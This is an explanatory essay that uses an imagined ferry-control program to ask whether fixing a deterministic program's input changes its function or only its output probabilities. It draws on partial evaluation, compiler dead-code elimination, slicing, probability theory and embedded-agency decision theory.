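# Does Fixing a Program's Inputs Change Its Function or Only the Probability of Its Outputs?

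## The question and a small program to test it on

A computer program is deterministic if it gives the same output every time it receives the same input. A pocket calculator, for example, always returns 5 for 2 + 3. Some deterministic programs contain instructions for several outputs but, because of where they operate, only ever receive one input, so they always give the same output. People disagree about the other outputs. Some say these outputs are still part of what the program does, and that the fixed input has only made them improbable. Others say an output with probability zero is not an option, so the program has no choice to reason about.

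Some of the disagreement is about words, since "fixing an input", "what a program does" and "option" each have more than one meaning. But some of it concerns decision theory, the study of rational choice, which usually describes choosing as comparing several actions and taking the best. If the chooser is a deterministic program, only one of those actions will happen, so a theory of choice has to explain what the program is comparing.

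### Programs, functions and runs

A program is a finite set of instructions that turns an input, the information it starts from, into an output, the result it returns. A run is one execution of the program on one input, so a program that is run every morning for a year has 365 runs, even if the input never changes.

A program's function is the complete mapping from each input the program accepts to the output it returns. For a simple program, this can be written as a two-column table. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes a video game this way, with a sequence of button presses as the input and a sequence of pixels as the output. The game's table would be extremely long, and no player would see more than a small part of it, but it would have a row for every sequence of presses the game accepts,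 including those nobody will ever try.

A program is different from its function, because two programs can take different steps and still have the same function, just as two people can do sums by different methods and always get the same answers. But a deterministic program has only one function. Taylor (2020), in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, relies on this point in discussing a robot that learns its own source code (the program as its programmer wrote it). Taylor argues that if the robot had acted differently on the same observations, its source code would have had to be different too.

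Determinism means that the function has exactly one output for each input. The output can still vary when the input does, and it is not necessarily predictable. With a long and complicated program, running it may be the only practical way to find out the output.

### The ferry program

Imagine a program that controls a ferry. It takes one of two inputs, "calm" or "storm", and scores three actions: sail, stay in harbour, and scuttle (sink the ferry on purpose). Its instructions are as follows.

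1. Read the weather.
2. Look up the score of each action in that weather.
3. Return the action with the highest score.
4. Carry out that action. For "sail", cast off. For "stay", keep the mooring lines tight. For "scuttle", open the valves in the hull.

The scores are these:

| Weather | Sail | Stay | Scuttle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 4 | −100 | sail |
| Storm | −50 | 4 | −100 | stay |

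Leaving out the scores gives the ferry program's function, *f*, which has two rows: *f*(calm) = sail and *f*(storm) = stay. A program with two inputs and three actions could have any of 3 × 3 = 9 functions.

A much shorter program has the same function: "If the weather is calm, return sail; otherwise return stay." It computes no scores and does not include scuttling. Someone who saw only the weather reports and the resulting actions could not tell the two programs apart.

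Now suppose the ferry works on a coast where the weather is always calm. Every morning the program reads "calm" and the ferry sails.

### Two positions on a coast without storms

One could argue that the storm row still belongs to what the program does, because a program is a rule and a rule covers cases that do not arise. The instructions on this coast are word for word the same as those of a ferry in rougher waters, and anyone with a copy can check what they give for "storm". The local weather does not change that result, only how often the program returns "stay", which here is never.

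Demski, in an exchange in the comments on Taylor's post, adds that describing an agent as a function from observations to actions involves accepting facts about what it would do on observations it never makes. He argues that someone who denies there are such facts but still reasons with such a function can be seen as abandoning the denial. Taylor answers that what a program returns on a given sensory input is a fact of logic and needs no special theory of what might have been. On both accounts the function has an entry for "storm", but they differ over what sort of fact that entry is.

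The opposing position starts from a particular morning, when the ferry program's input is "calm". The output "sail" follows from the program and that input, as 5 follows from 2 + 3. If the same program read the same input and returned "stay", it would have miscalculated, and the instructions leave no room for that. It is hard to see how "stay" could still be an option when the facts together rule it out.

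Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, states this view in its strongest form. Once a problem specifies both the agent and its surroundings down to the atom, the agent can make only one decision, and what it should do has a trivial answer: "The only action consistent with the problem statement". Leong does not conclude that decision theory is pointless, because he thinks a real decision problem returns if one sets aside some of the information about the agent. A personal essay, *"Could" doesn't apply after-the-fact*, extends the idea to any event, including one's own conduct. In its example, once a person has firmly resolved not to punch somebody, the punch could no longer happen.

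A person could accept the main premise of both positions. The argument from the storm row keeps the instructions fixed and varies the input, while the argument from the calm morning keeps both fixed and concerns the output. The disagreement begins when someone draws a further conclusion, for example that since the program has a storm row, the ferry could have stayed in harbour this morning, or that since the ferry could not have stayed this morning, the storm row is no part of what the program does. Whether either inference is sound depends on what "never taken" refers to.

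### Three things that are never taken

On the calm coast, the ferry never stays in harbour and never sinks itself. There are three different items to distinguish here, so it is not enough to list both as things the program does not do.

A branch is a sequence of instructions that a program follows only under some condition. An **unexercised branch** is one that some acceptable input would reach, but that no input which actually occurs does reach. The instruction to keep the mooring lines tight is an example, because "storm" is an acceptable input that would lead to it, but storms do not occur here. Whether a branch is unexercised depends on the coast as much as on the program. If the ferry were moved to a stormier harbour, the same program would run this branch whenever there was a storm.

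A rejected option is an action that the program evaluates in a run but does not return. In a calm run, the program looks up 4 for staying and −100 for scuttling, compares both with the 10 for sailing, and returns neither. These steps take place in every calm run and would appear in a log of the program's activity. The program would also have two rejected options on a storm morning, sailing at −50 and scuttling at −100, so having rejected options does not depend on constant weather.

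A **dead branch** is one that no acceptable input reaches. The instruction to open the valves is the example here, because scuttling the ferry has the lowest score in both kinds of weather. Towing the ferry to another harbour would not make the program reach that instruction. Somebody would have to change the program itself, either by raising the score for scuttling or by adding a third kind of weather in which scuttling scored highest.

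The same word can refer to more than one of these. On a calm morning, "stay" refers both to a rejected option, which the program scored 4 and passed over, and to an unexercised branch, the mooring instruction, which runs in a storm. "Scuttle" refers both to an option that the program scores and rejects every morning and to a dead branch, the instruction for carrying it out, which can never run.

The short program helps to show that these are separate matters. It has the same storm row, so on the calm coast it too has an unexercised branch. But it has no rejected options, because it evaluates nothing, and no dead branch, because it has no instructions about valves. We can therefore tell from the function what the ferry would do in a storm, but we have to inspect the program to learn whether it rejected any options or contains dead code. According to a comment beneath *Decision theory: An outline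 of some upcoming posts* (2009), whether something is an agent also depends on what happens inside it. An agent evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one it prefers, and a planet is not an agent because nothing going on in it amounts to such an evaluation. By that test, the ferry program would be an agent and the short program would not, although they have the same function.

Probabilities don't distinguish the cases either. If calm weather is certain, the program's probabilities of returning "stay" and "scuttle" are both zero. The probability of "stay" is zero because of the climate, whereas the probability of "scuttle" is zero because of the scores and would remain zero in any climate.

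### Why the question matters to choice

The ferry program returns "sail" on a calm morning because 10 is more than 4. The 4 is meant to be the value of staying in harbour on a calm morning, but given its function, the ferry never does that. The program needs a figure for an event that its instructions exclude, and it might return the wrong action if that figure were missing or wrong. If staying had been scored 12 by mistake, the ferry would have stayed in harbour all year.

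The short program skips the comparison and simply returns the right action, but the programmer first had to work out that sailing is the right action in calm weather. Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Possibility and Could-ness* that a program that has to find the best action for itself cannot begin by returning the only output it can have, because it must first suppose that it takes various actions and trace what would follow from each.

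The ferry program's task is easy because its scores come from a ready-made table. Demski and Garrabrant use two imaginary characters to explain why that matters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, so he can treat the game as a function and ask what each input would lead to without thinking about himself. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is itself a fact about that environment, and because she takes only one, it is unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

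With its table, the ferry program is in Alexei's position. It would be in Emmy's if we replaced the table with a complete description of the harbour, including the onboard computer and the program running on it, and had the program work out from this description what each action would lead to. In calm weather, the description implies that the ferry sails, but the program must still use it to work out what would happen if the ferry stayed. The most familiar way of calculating this ends in a division by zero.

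Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, divide the difficulty into two questions. The first is which actions a deterministic procedure "could" have taken, given that it will select exactly one. The second is what would have happened under each of those actions. For the ferry on a calm morning, the first question is whether staying belongs on the list of possible actions, and the second is where the 4 comes from. Their paper concentrates on the second and takes the list as given. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), they admit that asking what would happen if the procedure selected a different action seems ill-defined at first glance. They pursue the question anyway because a decision procedure inside a deterministic world faces it.

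Philosophers face a version of this question too. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson start from the claim that rational agents face choices even when they take determinism seriously. They report growing pressure to give up either that claim or causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause and seems to go badly wrong in some deterministic cases.

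Both positions from the calm coast appear in Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026). Demski defines a decision procedure as a function from situations to actions, and he allows a decision problem to depend on that function's outputs in several situations, including some that a predictor merely imagines. He also proposes that an agent's beliefs should match what actually happens, so the agent should give probability zero to every action it will not choose. Theories that evaluate an action by supposing the agent takes it and updating on that cannot then score the rejected actions. Demski says there are several possible ways around this and does not commit to one.

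## What fixing an input does to the function and to the output probabilities

The ferry program on the coast without storms receives "calm" every morning, so its input is fixed. "Fixing the input" can mean at least four different acts, some of which change more than others.

A passenger might see "calm" on the ferry's weather screen and become certain that this is the input. She has *learned* the input without changing anything about the ferry. An engineer who disconnects the weather sensor and wires the computer to receive "calm" every morning has *set* the input. The program and its function are unchanged, but the input no longer depends on the weather.

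A mathematician might *restrict* the function by crossing out the storm row in her copy and studying the row that is left. This gives her a new function with one row, but the ferry still runs the old program. A programmer might *build* the input into the code by replacing the instruction to read the weather with "calm". The result is a new program that treats every morning as calm.

The differences show up if a storm comes after all:

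| Act | Program | Function | What the ferry does in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that it is calm | same | same | stays |
| Setting the input to calm | same | same | sails |
| Restricting the function to calm | same | new, with one row | stays |
| Building calm into the code | new | new, the same output in any weather | sails |

The ferry sails into the storm whether the engineer sets the program's input or the programmer builds that input into the code, but the two changes are undone differently. Once the engineer reconnects the sensor, the ferry stays in harbour during storms again, because the program still has its row for storms. Reconnecting a sensor would not fix the programmer's version, so somebody would have to restore the old code.

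### Equal functions and smaller domains

Whether fixing an input changes a function depends on when two functions count as the same. The textbook *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) gives the standard definition, which is that two functions from a set A to a set B are equal if they have the same value for every member of A. The set A is the domain, which for a program is the set of inputs it accepts.

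For them a function is only a set of ordered pairs, and it can be fully defined without a method for computing it, as with "the *n*th digit of pi". In this notation the ferry program's function *f* is {(calm, sail), (storm, stay)}.

That set includes nothing about how often storms occur or what anyone believes about them, so neither the passenger nor the engineer can alter it. This is the best reason for thinking that fixing an input does not change the function.

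Restricting a function, by contrast, means keeping only the pairs whose input belongs to a smaller set. Restricting *f* to {calm} gives {(calm, sail)}. This function has the same output as *f* for calm, but it is not equal to *f* because it lacks a pair that *f* has.

We get the same answer if we treat the restricted function as a partial function, meaning one that may have no value for some inputs. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, two partial functions are the same only if, for each input, both have the same value or neither has one. For "storm", *f* has a value and the restricted function has none, so they are different functions.

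Fixing some of a program's inputs gives us a different function to study, defined only on the inputs still allowed, but it does not change the program's instructions.

### From two inputs to one

With more than one input, there is a further step that is easy to confuse with restriction. Suppose the company adds the tide as a second input, and that the ferry can never leave at low tide. The larger program has this function, *F*:

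| Weather | Tide | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | sail |
| Calm | Low | stay |
| Storm | High | stay |
| Storm | Low | stay |

Restricting *F* to calm weather removes the bottom two rows. The result is still a function of the weather and the tide, although the weather is the same in both remaining rows. Freezing the weather at calm removes the weather column as well as those rows, leaving a function of the tide alone. Its value is "sail" at high tide and "stay" at low tide. In general, freezing *x* at the value *a* turns *f*(*x*, *y*) into a function *g* of *y* alone, where *g*(*y*) = *f*(*a*, *y*).

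Jones and colleagues report that mathematicians call fixing an argument "restriction" or "projection", and that logicians call it "currying". Here, "restriction" means only removing rows.

Strictly speaking, currying rearranges *F* before any input is fixed. The curried version takes the weather first and returns a function of the tide. For "calm" it returns the function just described, and for "storm" it returns one whose value is always "stay". Currying loses no information, because all four answers are still available. Information is lost only if someone supplies "calm", keeps the returned function and discards the rest.

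The original ferry program's only input is the weather, so fixing the weather leaves nothing to vary and reduces the program to a single value, "sail".

### Kleene's s-m-n theorem

Fixing an input is an operation on functions. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in his s-m-n theorem that a program can carry out the matching operation on programs.

Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the simplest case. There is a program *s* that takes two things, another program *p* and a value *a*, and returns a new program. If we call the new program *p*ₐ, then for every value *b*,

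*p*ₐ(*b*) = *p*(*a*, *b*).

The general version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, fixes any number of inputs at once. Number all programs, and write Run(*i*; …) for the output of program number *i* on the inputs after the semicolon. For any *m* and *n* there is a function *s* such that

Run(*s*(*i*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ); *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) ≃ Run(*i*; *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

The number *m* counts the inputs that are fixed and *n* counts those left open. The sign ≃ means that either the two sides have the same value or neither has one, as happens when a run never finishes. The function *s* is also primitive recursive, so computing it always takes a finite number of steps. One can therefore always produce the specialised program, even if running it would never finish.

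Jones starts with a program that reads two inputs, *q* and *d*, carries out some commands and writes the result. To fix *q*, he removes it from the list of inputs and adds an instruction that sets it to the chosen value. The commands stay the same. In the ferry program, "Read the weather" becomes "Let the weather be calm".

The new program still contains the instruction to keep the mooring lines tight, with the same wording. In the old program this branch was unexercised, but a storm would have led to it. The new program accepts no weather reports, so no input can lead to the branch and it is now dead.

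By the theorem, fixing an input produces a second program with its own function and leaves the first program's number, text and function unchanged. The second program's function has no storm row, but it doesn't follow that the first program's function lacks one.

People often describe a program and its fixed input as one thing, so whether fixing the input changes the function depends on what "the program" means. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (2016) describes specialising a program that raises numbers to a power by fixing its exponent at 2, which gives a program that only squares numbers. The original program can also cube them. Similarly, if the ferry's program is just the instructions on the computer, the calm coast leaves its function unchanged. If it also includes a permanent supply of calm mornings, its function is only to output "sail".

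### Partial evaluation

Kleene wanted to know which functions a procedure can compute, and speed did not matter to him. According to Jones and colleagues, the specialised programs his construction produced were slower than the originals. Partial evaluation is the practical counterpart of that construction, and its main purpose is to produce faster specialised programs. A partial evaluator takes a program and part of that program's input. It performs every calculation that depends only on the known part and writes code for the remaining calculations.

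Their example is a program that computes *x* to the power *n*. If *n* is 0, it returns 1. If *n* is even, it computes the power for *n*/2 and squares the result. If *n* is odd, it computes the power for *n* − 1 and multiplies the result by *x*. If *n* is known to be 5, the answer is *x* times the fourth power, the fourth power is the square of the second, and so on. The partial evaluator can carry out every test on *n* without knowing *x*, so the program it writes has no tests left, only the expression *x* × ((*x*²)²). Knowing that *x* is 5 without knowing *n* would not make the program significantly faster, because *n* determines which steps it takes.

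In the ferry program, the weather determines every step. Given "calm", a partial evaluator looks up 10, 4 and −100, finds that 10 is the highest, and writes a program that amounts to "return sail". The comparison happens once, during specialisation, and is not repeated when the specialised program runs on the ferry. That program no longer contains the rejected options or the mooring instruction.

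People specialise programs because fixed inputs are common. *Cheesecloth* (2023), a paper on proving that software has security flaws without revealing them, gives the example of a configuration file that someone adds after installing a program. The file stays the same in every run, while the data arriving over a network changes. If someone edits the file, the specialised program is out of date, and they have to specialise the general program again.

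*Online and Offline Partial Evaluation* gives a test for whether a partial evaluator is correct. If *P*(*x*, *y*) is the original program and *c* is the known value of *x*, the specialised program must agree with *P*(*c*, *y*) for every *y*. The test does not cover any other value of *x*.

"Return sail" passes because it agrees with the original in calm weather. In a storm, the specialised ferry would sail and score −50, whereas the original would stay and score 4, a difference that would matter to a buyer from a stormier harbour. To compare the two as functions of the weather, we can treat "return sail" as a program that accepts a weather report and ignores it. Its function is then {(calm, sail), (storm, sail)}, which differs from *f* in one pair. So partial evaluation can work exactly as intended and still produce a program with a different function.

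### What a compiler may delete

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a machine, and most compilers also try to make the result shorter or faster. They normally have to preserve what the code does for every acceptable input, regardless of how often each input occurs.

Suppose the ferry program's code includes its table of scores. A compiler can check both kinds of weather, find that scuttling never has the highest score, and leave out the instruction to open the valves. This doesn't change any run, because no acceptable input leads to that instruction. Leaving out the mooring instruction would be an error even if every morning for a century had been calm, because "storm" is still an acceptable input and the ferry would drift in one.

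A compiler has to preserve the storm row but not the rejected options, so it could also turn the ferry program into the short program, which only checks whether the weather is calm and scores nothing.

Compilers cannot find every dead branch, so they delete only those they can show to be dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever finish. A program reaches a branch placed directly after a calculation only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect detector of dead branches could be used to determine whether any calculation finishes, which no procedure can do in every case.

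Compilers can still use information about how a program usually runs. Some let a programmer run the program on sample inputs first and record which branches run. Hubicka, in a message to the developers of the GCC compiler, explains that GCC then makes the other branches as small as possible, even if that makes them slower. This caused trouble for the Firefox browser because the computer that built it had a set of processor instructions that the computer used for speed tests lacked. The tests therefore ran branches that had never run during the recording, which GCC had treated as unimportant but kept in the program. A change to GCC made some of the tests several times faster.

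Just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs, take a larger risk by producing fast code that is correct only under certain assumptions. *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Flückiger, 2017) explains that when an assumption fails, the system has to find equivalent code that does not depend on it, convert the program's current state to suit that code, and continue from there. A ferry program handled this way would run as "return sail" plus a weather check, and would switch back to the full version in a storm, so its function would still be *f*. Without the check and the switch, it would be the specialised program, which returns "sail" even in a storm.

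### From input probabilities to output probabilities

The function does not contain any probabilities. To obtain some, we need an input distribution, which gives each acceptable input a probability. The probability of an output is then the total probability of the inputs that lead to it:

P(output = *a*) = the sum of P(*x*) over all inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *a*.

With a 0.1 chance of a storm, "sail" has the probability of calm weather, 0.9, and "stay" has the probability of a storm, 0.1. No input leads to "scuttle", so there is nothing to add up and its probability is 0. Other climates give other figures:

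| Chance of a storm | Sail | Stay | Scuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *s* | 1 − *s* | *s* | 0 |

The same function *f* produces every line. If the ferry moves from a coast with occasional storms to one with none, the second line replaces the first, but *f* still has both its rows.

This partly supports the view that fixing an input only makes the other outputs improbable. The view holds for "stay", whose probability rises as soon as storms become possible, but not for "scuttle", which has probability zero under every input distribution.

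The output probabilities do not determine the function. If storms come on half of all mornings, *f* gives "sail" and "stay" a probability of 0.5 each, but so does a program that stays in harbour when it is calm and sails when it is stormy. A log that paired each output with the day's weather would soon distinguish the two programs. On the calm coast, though, *f* and the program that always sails would produce identical logs.

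Conditional probabilities also fail to give the function's output for an input that has probability 0. The probability of "stay" given a storm is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a storm. On the calm coast, that is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, even though *f*(storm) is "stay" there, as it is everywhere else.

### Learning that it is calm and setting it to calm

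Learning the input and setting it both make "calm" certain, so both give output probabilities of 1, 0 and 0. But they imply different things about the sea.

Suppose that storms come on one morning in ten and that the sensor is wrong one time in ten, whatever the weather. The program's input is the sensor's reading, which may not match the sea. A passenger who sees "calm" on the screen should use both rates to work out the chance of a storm. The chance that the sea is calm and the reading is correct is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that there is a storm and the reading is wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The screen shows "calm" only in these two cases, so the chance of a storm given that reading is 0.01 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. Revising probabilities in this way after learning a fact is called conditioning.

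Now suppose the engineer has wired the input to "calm". The screen shows the same word, but it would show that word in any weather, so it is no evidence about the sea. The chance of a storm is still 10%. This is an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable from outside and so removes its dependence on its usual causes.

The ferry sails whether a real reading shows "calm" or the input is fixed at "calm", but the average scores differ. Sailing scores 10 in calm weather and −50 in a storm. On mornings when a real reading shows "calm", the average is about 9.3. With the input fixed at "calm", the average is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, the same as if the ferry never left harbour.

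Neither act changes the function, because the two differ only in what happens before the program receives its input. On a coast where storms have probability zero, even that difference disappears, since the chance of a storm is zero before and after both acts. That may be why people who discuss a permanently fixed input seldom say which act they mean. Intervening on the *output*, as some theories of choice propose for an agent's own decision, is more drastic, because the action then no longer depends on the weather as *f* describes.

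### Probability zero and impossibility

In probability theory, an event with probability zero can still happen, so the zeros for "stay" and "scuttle" on the calm coast do not by themselves show that either is impossible. Suppose someone draws a number at random from the interval between 0 and 1, with no part of the interval favoured over any other. The probability that the number falls within a given stretch is the length of the stretch. A single point has no length, so the probability of drawing exactly 0.5, or any other single number, is zero. But the draw does produce a number, and that number had probability zero beforehand.

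Suppose a ferry program takes as input a wind speed drawn uniformly from between 0 and 40 knots, and returns "stay" if the speed is exactly 20 and "sail" otherwise. The outputs "stay" and "scuttle" both have probability zero, but no wind speed would produce "scuttle", while 20 knots, which is a valid input and as possible as any other speed, produces "stay".

A real computer cannot reproduce the interval example exactly, because it stores numbers to a finite number of digits, so each number it can draw has a small positive probability. Giving an input probability zero is still different from excluding it. The calm coast example can make the two look the same, because it has only two possible inputs and we could remove "storm" without changing any probability. With the interval, we could not remove every input of probability zero, because no inputs would remain.

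So we need a further reason to conclude that an output with probability zero is impossible. For "scuttle", the reason is that no row of the function ends in it. For "stay", the reason would have to be something about the weather, such as a breakwater that makes storms in the harbour physically impossible. We can't tell from the zero alone whether there is a breakwater or someone has merely assumed good weather.

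### Programs that use random numbers

The rule that a fixed input gives a fixed output seems to fail for programs that use random numbers. Suppose the ferry needs regular maintenance, so on each calm morning the program now draws a random digit from 0 to 9 and returns "stay" if the digit is 0. The weather is the same on all these mornings, but the ferry stays in harbour on about one in ten of them.

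The action is no longer a function of the weather alone, because "calm" has two possible outputs. It is a function of the weather and the digit together, and that function's table has 2 × 10 = 20 rows, each with exactly one output. If we count the digit as part of the input, the program is deterministic again, and all the randomness is in what it receives. The fixed-input rule then holds, but fixing the input means holding both the weather and the digit constant.

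Counting the random part as input also makes it possible to answer questions that can't be answered from probabilities alone. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, a forum post, considers a process that receives a 0 or a 1 and returns the same number 75% of the time. One design copies the input with probability 0.75 and reverses it with probability 0.25. Another copies the input with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it, returning 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.25. Both designs return the input 75% of the time, whether it is 0 or 1.

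If the process received 0 and returned 0, we can ask what it would have returned on that occasion had it received 1. In the first design, it must have been copying, since reversing would have given 1, so it would certainly have returned 1. In the second design, it was either copying or returning 0 regardless of the input, and copying is twice as likely, so it would have returned 1 with probability 2/3. These answers differ even though the two designs have identical output probabilities for every input.

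The post's author later found a remedy in the literature, which is to put all the randomness into external variables and make everything else a deterministic function of them. A hidden draw then determines whether the process copies, reverses or ignores its input, and the table has separate rows for each value of that draw.

### Who decides which inputs a program accepts

Everything above depends on a list of acceptable inputs. The mooring instruction counts as unexercised, rather than dead, because "storm" is on the list. A critic could say that the list is arbitrary, so the whole dispute might come down to how somebody chose to draw it up. If the company announced that the program accepts only "calm", *f* would have one row, the mooring instruction would be dead, and "return sail" would compute the same function as the original.

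The objection is right that the code alone does not determine which function a program has. Jones and colleagues point out that one definition can fit several domains. "Multiply the number by itself" defines one function on the whole numbers from zero up and another on all whole numbers, including negatives. The domain also matters for the two ferry programs. If someone types in "fog", the ferry program looks for a row of scores, finds none and stops with an error, while the short program returns "stay" because the input is not "calm". The two programs have the same function if the only acceptable inputs are "calm" and "storm", but not if "fog" is also acceptable.

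Programmers deal with this through an agreement that Khlebnikov and Lakos, in *Contracts, Undefined Behavior, and Defensive Programming*, call a contract. A function has a wide contract if it places no conditions on its use, and a narrow one if it does. For example, removing the last item from a list has a narrow contract in C++, because the list must not be empty. If someone breaks the condition, the contract does not specify what will happen. Embedded Artistry's *A Guide to Undefined Behavior in C and C++, Part 1* relays a classification by the computer scientist John Regehr, which sorts functions by whether their behaviour is defined for all inputs, some or none.

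These agreements affect how a compiler may simplify a program. Nayuki's *Undefined behavior in C and C++ programs* discusses a test of whether a whole number *x* is greater than *x* + 1. This is never true in ordinary arithmetic, but a computer has a largest number it can store, and adding 1 to that number causes an overflow. The rules of C and C++ leave the result undefined, so a compiler may ignore the case and reduce the test to "return false". With a certain compiler setting, the largest number plus 1 becomes the most negative number. The test must then return "true" for that one input, so the compiler may no longer simplify it this way. Whether the compiler may simplify the same code therefore depends on how the rules define the result for a single input.

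People choose the domain, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. One poor choice is to accept exactly the inputs that occur. A program's function would then gain a new input-output pair on the morning of the first storm, although nobody had changed the program. Until then, nobody could be sure what its function was. Two programs that were never run would have the same empty function, even if one was written to steer ferries and the other to play chess. Asking whether fixing an input changes the function would also be pointless, because the answer would be yes by definition.

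Using probabilities instead of events works no better. Each input to the program that reads the wind speed has probability zero, so removing every such input would leave the program with no acceptable inputs, yet it would still return an action every morning.

The objection is still right that any claim about a program's "function" is incomplete until someone specifies the domain. Suppose two harbours have identical records of unbroken calm, and a company in each buys a ferry with the same program. The first company's contract covers both kinds of weather, while the second's covers only calm weather. In the first harbour, the mooring instruction is an unexercised branch, which a compiler has to keep. In the second, it is a dead branch, which a compiler given the contract's terms may leave out.

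## Whether branches that are not run belong to a program's behaviour

In the harbour whose contract covers storms, the ferry program's function includes the storm row even if no storm ever comes. Someone who thinks unused branches are not part of what a program does could accept this, because they may be talking about the program's behaviour, a word with two meanings, rather than its function.

*Run behaviour* is what happens in one run. On a calm morning, the ferry program's run behaviour includes comparing the scores and casting off, but not keeping the mooring lines tight. *Overall behaviour* is what the program would do on every acceptable input, so it also includes keeping the lines tight in a storm. The program's function includes the outputs of its overall behaviour but not the steps.

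### Slicing a program

Programmers use both meanings when they analyse code. For example, someone who finds a wrong number in a program's output may want to see only the lines that affect that number. They can delete lines to make a slice, which is a shorter program that still gives the same values for whatever they have chosen to follow.

*Statistical Program Dependence Approximation* (Lee, 2022) gives the example of a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10, using a counter to track the next number, and prints both the total and the counter. To follow only the counter, we can delete the three lines that deal with the total, and the program still prints 11, the counter's final value.

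That program takes no input, so it has only one possible run. If a program does take inputs, we have to decide which runs the slice should match. A static slice has to match the original on all possible inputs, whereas a dynamic slice has to match it only on particular ones. Lee reproduces a formal definition from a 2014 paper, by which a dynamic slice must satisfy two conditions:

1. We can obtain it from the original program by deleting zero or more statements.
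2. Whenever the original finishes on one of the chosen inputs, the slice also finishes, and PROJ(*T*) = PROJ(*T*′).

Here *T* is the sequence of states in the original's run, *T*′ is the sequence in the slice's run, and PROJ picks out the values being followed. Binkley and Gallagher explain in *Program Slicing* that information from the run makes dynamic slices smaller than static ones but limits their use to that run's input.

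Suppose we want to follow the ferry's position at the end of each run. A dynamic slice for "calm" can leave out the mooring instruction, all the storm scores, and the calm score for staying, since sailing still has the highest score without it. A static slice, like a compiler, has to keep the mooring instruction, but it can leave out the scores for scuttling because they never affect the result. So a static slice can omit a step that happens every morning and keep one that never happens.

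Which slice is better depends on its purpose. The dynamic slice is enough to find out why the ferry left harbour last Tuesday, but a company that wants to use the shorter program in a stormier harbour needs the static slice.

### The case against unused branches

The argument that an unused branch is no part of what a program does can be set out as follows:

1. What a system does in a run depends only on the events in that run.
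2. Removing a branch that the run does not reach changes none of those events.
3. So the branch is no part of what the system does in that run.

If "what a system does" means run behaviour, the first premise is true almost by definition. The second premise holds for the ferry program, though it can fail in special cases, such as a program that measures the length of its own code. The argument therefore succeeds for run behaviour, but it fails for overall behaviour because what the program would do in a storm doesn't depend on the events of a calm morning.

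One could try to extend the argument by claiming that running a program is nothing more than going through the right events. The ferry's computer would then be running the same program with or without the mooring instruction, as long as the weather stayed calm. Philosophers have examined this claim while debating what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Much of that debate is about whether computation could produce consciousness, but it also depends on when two systems are running the same program, and we can consider that question separately.

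### Whether a rock could run the ferry program

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore label all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and all its states during the second, fourth and sixth "B". With these labels, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

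The same method works for the ferry program on a calm morning. We could label the rock's states in three successive minutes "reading calm", "comparing scores" and "choosing sail". If running a program only required going through the right sequence of states, the rock would have run the ferry program.

Chalmers replies that the rock matches only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it passes through on one run. An object carries out the automaton only if it would make the right transition from every state, including states it never enters. If the automaton also has a rule for going from C to D, the rock would have to go to D if it were ever in C. Putnam's method assigns no physical states to C, so it can't show that they lead to D. Even the transitions that did occur were unreliable, because slightly different surroundings might have sent the rock into some other state.

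Putnam had already dismissed a related requirement, that the rock would not have gone into B if it had not been in A. He thought such claims relied on a vague idea of how similar one possible situation is to another. Chalmers requires only that in all situations, or perhaps most, an object in state A goes into state B, however it came to be in A. He says this requirement doesn't involve similarity.

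This requirement is easy to meet for automata without inputs, since Chalmers proves that any object containing a clock and a dial can meet it. The clock goes through its states in a fixed order regardless of its surroundings, and the dial stays wherever it is set. We match the automaton's actual run to the clock's states with the dial at 1, and match sequences that begin from states the run did not reach to the clock's states at other dial settings. Every transition is then reliable, including those the run did not use.

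An automaton with inputs is much harder to implement than one without, because there must be a correct transition for every combination of state and input. A clock would continue in the same way whatever input it received. If a calm coast turned the ferry's program into one without inputs, a clock and a dial could run it, but they could not if "storm" still counted as an input.

For automata with inputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any object with the right relation between inputs and outputs carries out the automaton. Chalmers objects that two very different automata can share that relation. One might output 0 for every number, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He finds that an object carrying out the simple automaton would also carry out the complicated one if it had a dial and a record of all its inputs. To avoid this result, he divides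 each state into parts and requires each part to correspond to a separate part of the object. By that standard, a computer running the short ferry program would not also be running the long one merely because it kept a weather log.

Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues in *Computation in Context* that even if every physical system carried out every computation, the idea of carrying out a computation need not be trivial, because computational descriptions depend on context. Someone who counts only the events in a run could therefore accept that the rock runs the ferry program, and add that we seldom have reason to describe rocks that way. But when we say that the ferry's computer responds to the weather, we seem to mean more than that it went through a sequence of events.

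### Machinery that never moves

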